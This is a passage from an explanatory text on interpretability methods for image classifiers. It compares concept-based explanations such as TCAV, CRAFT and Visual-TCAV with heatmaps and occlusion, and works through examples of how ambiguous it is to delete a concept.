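The study did not include heatmaps. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite other work in which people preferred concepts to heatmaps because concepts resemble human reasoning, but a preference is evidence only of plausibility. The direct comparisons described earlier had mixed results. CRAFT with concept heatmaps beat occlusion in two of three tasks, while ACE beat it in none. TCAV had an advantage over SmoothGrad only among people who knew about possible artefacts. These experiments measured predictions and ratings, so they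 cannot show whether concepts reduce confirmation bias.

### Combining concepts with heatmaps and occlusion

Several methods try to show both where something mattered, as a heatmap does, and what it was, as a concept score does. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) first uses a concept activation vector to map where the network detected the concept. This map is the same for every class, so to find how much the concept contributed to a particular class, the method computes Integrated Gradients scores for a layer's activations, weights them by how closely each part of the layer is related to the concept, and counts them only where the map is active.

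For example, suppose the map is 1 on an animal's flank, where the network strongly detects spots, and 0 in the sky, where it detects none. If the weighted scores are 0.4 for the flank and 0.3 for the sky, the concept's contribution is 1 · 0.4 + 0 · 0.3 = 0.4. In one of their examples, a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the "dalmatian" score. TCAV could only have shown that spots matter to the "dalmatian" class in general.

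The hybrid still depends on choices required by the two methods it combines. The user picks the concept and its example pictures, and Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, which is now a layer filled with zeros instead of a black picture. For networks with more than two classes, the hybrid keeps only positive contributions, so it doesn't show concepts that count against a class. De Santis and colleagues also mention CAVLI, which divides a picture into superpixels as LIME does and measures how similar each one is to a concept.

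Other hybrids, such as CRAFT, perturb the concepts themselves. They still need perturbation because, as with individual features, saying that stripes mattered means comparing the model's output with what it would have been without them. Someone therefore has to decide what "without stripes" means.

Kumar and Ahuja argue that this is no clearer for concepts than for pixels. Take the piece of a tiger cat whose activations are (3, 5), made up of two parts stripes, with direction (1, 2), and one part fur, with direction (1, 1). Suppose the class score is the sum of the two activations, which is 8. There are two obvious ways to delete the stripes:

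- Set their amount to zero and keep the fur. This leaves (1, 1) and a score of 2, so stripes contributed 6.
- Remove everything that points in the direction of stripes. This leaves (0.4, −0.2) and a score of 0.2, so stripes contributed 7.8.

The second way also removes most of the fur, because the two directions are similar. It produces a negative activation, which many networks never do at such a layer. The later layers would then receive an out-of-distribution input, as they do when a grey square covers the cat's face. SURF avoids deletion, but only because the last layer is a weighted sum. At earlier layers, the output depends on the concepts in a more complex way, and Kumar and Ahuja leave those layers to future work.
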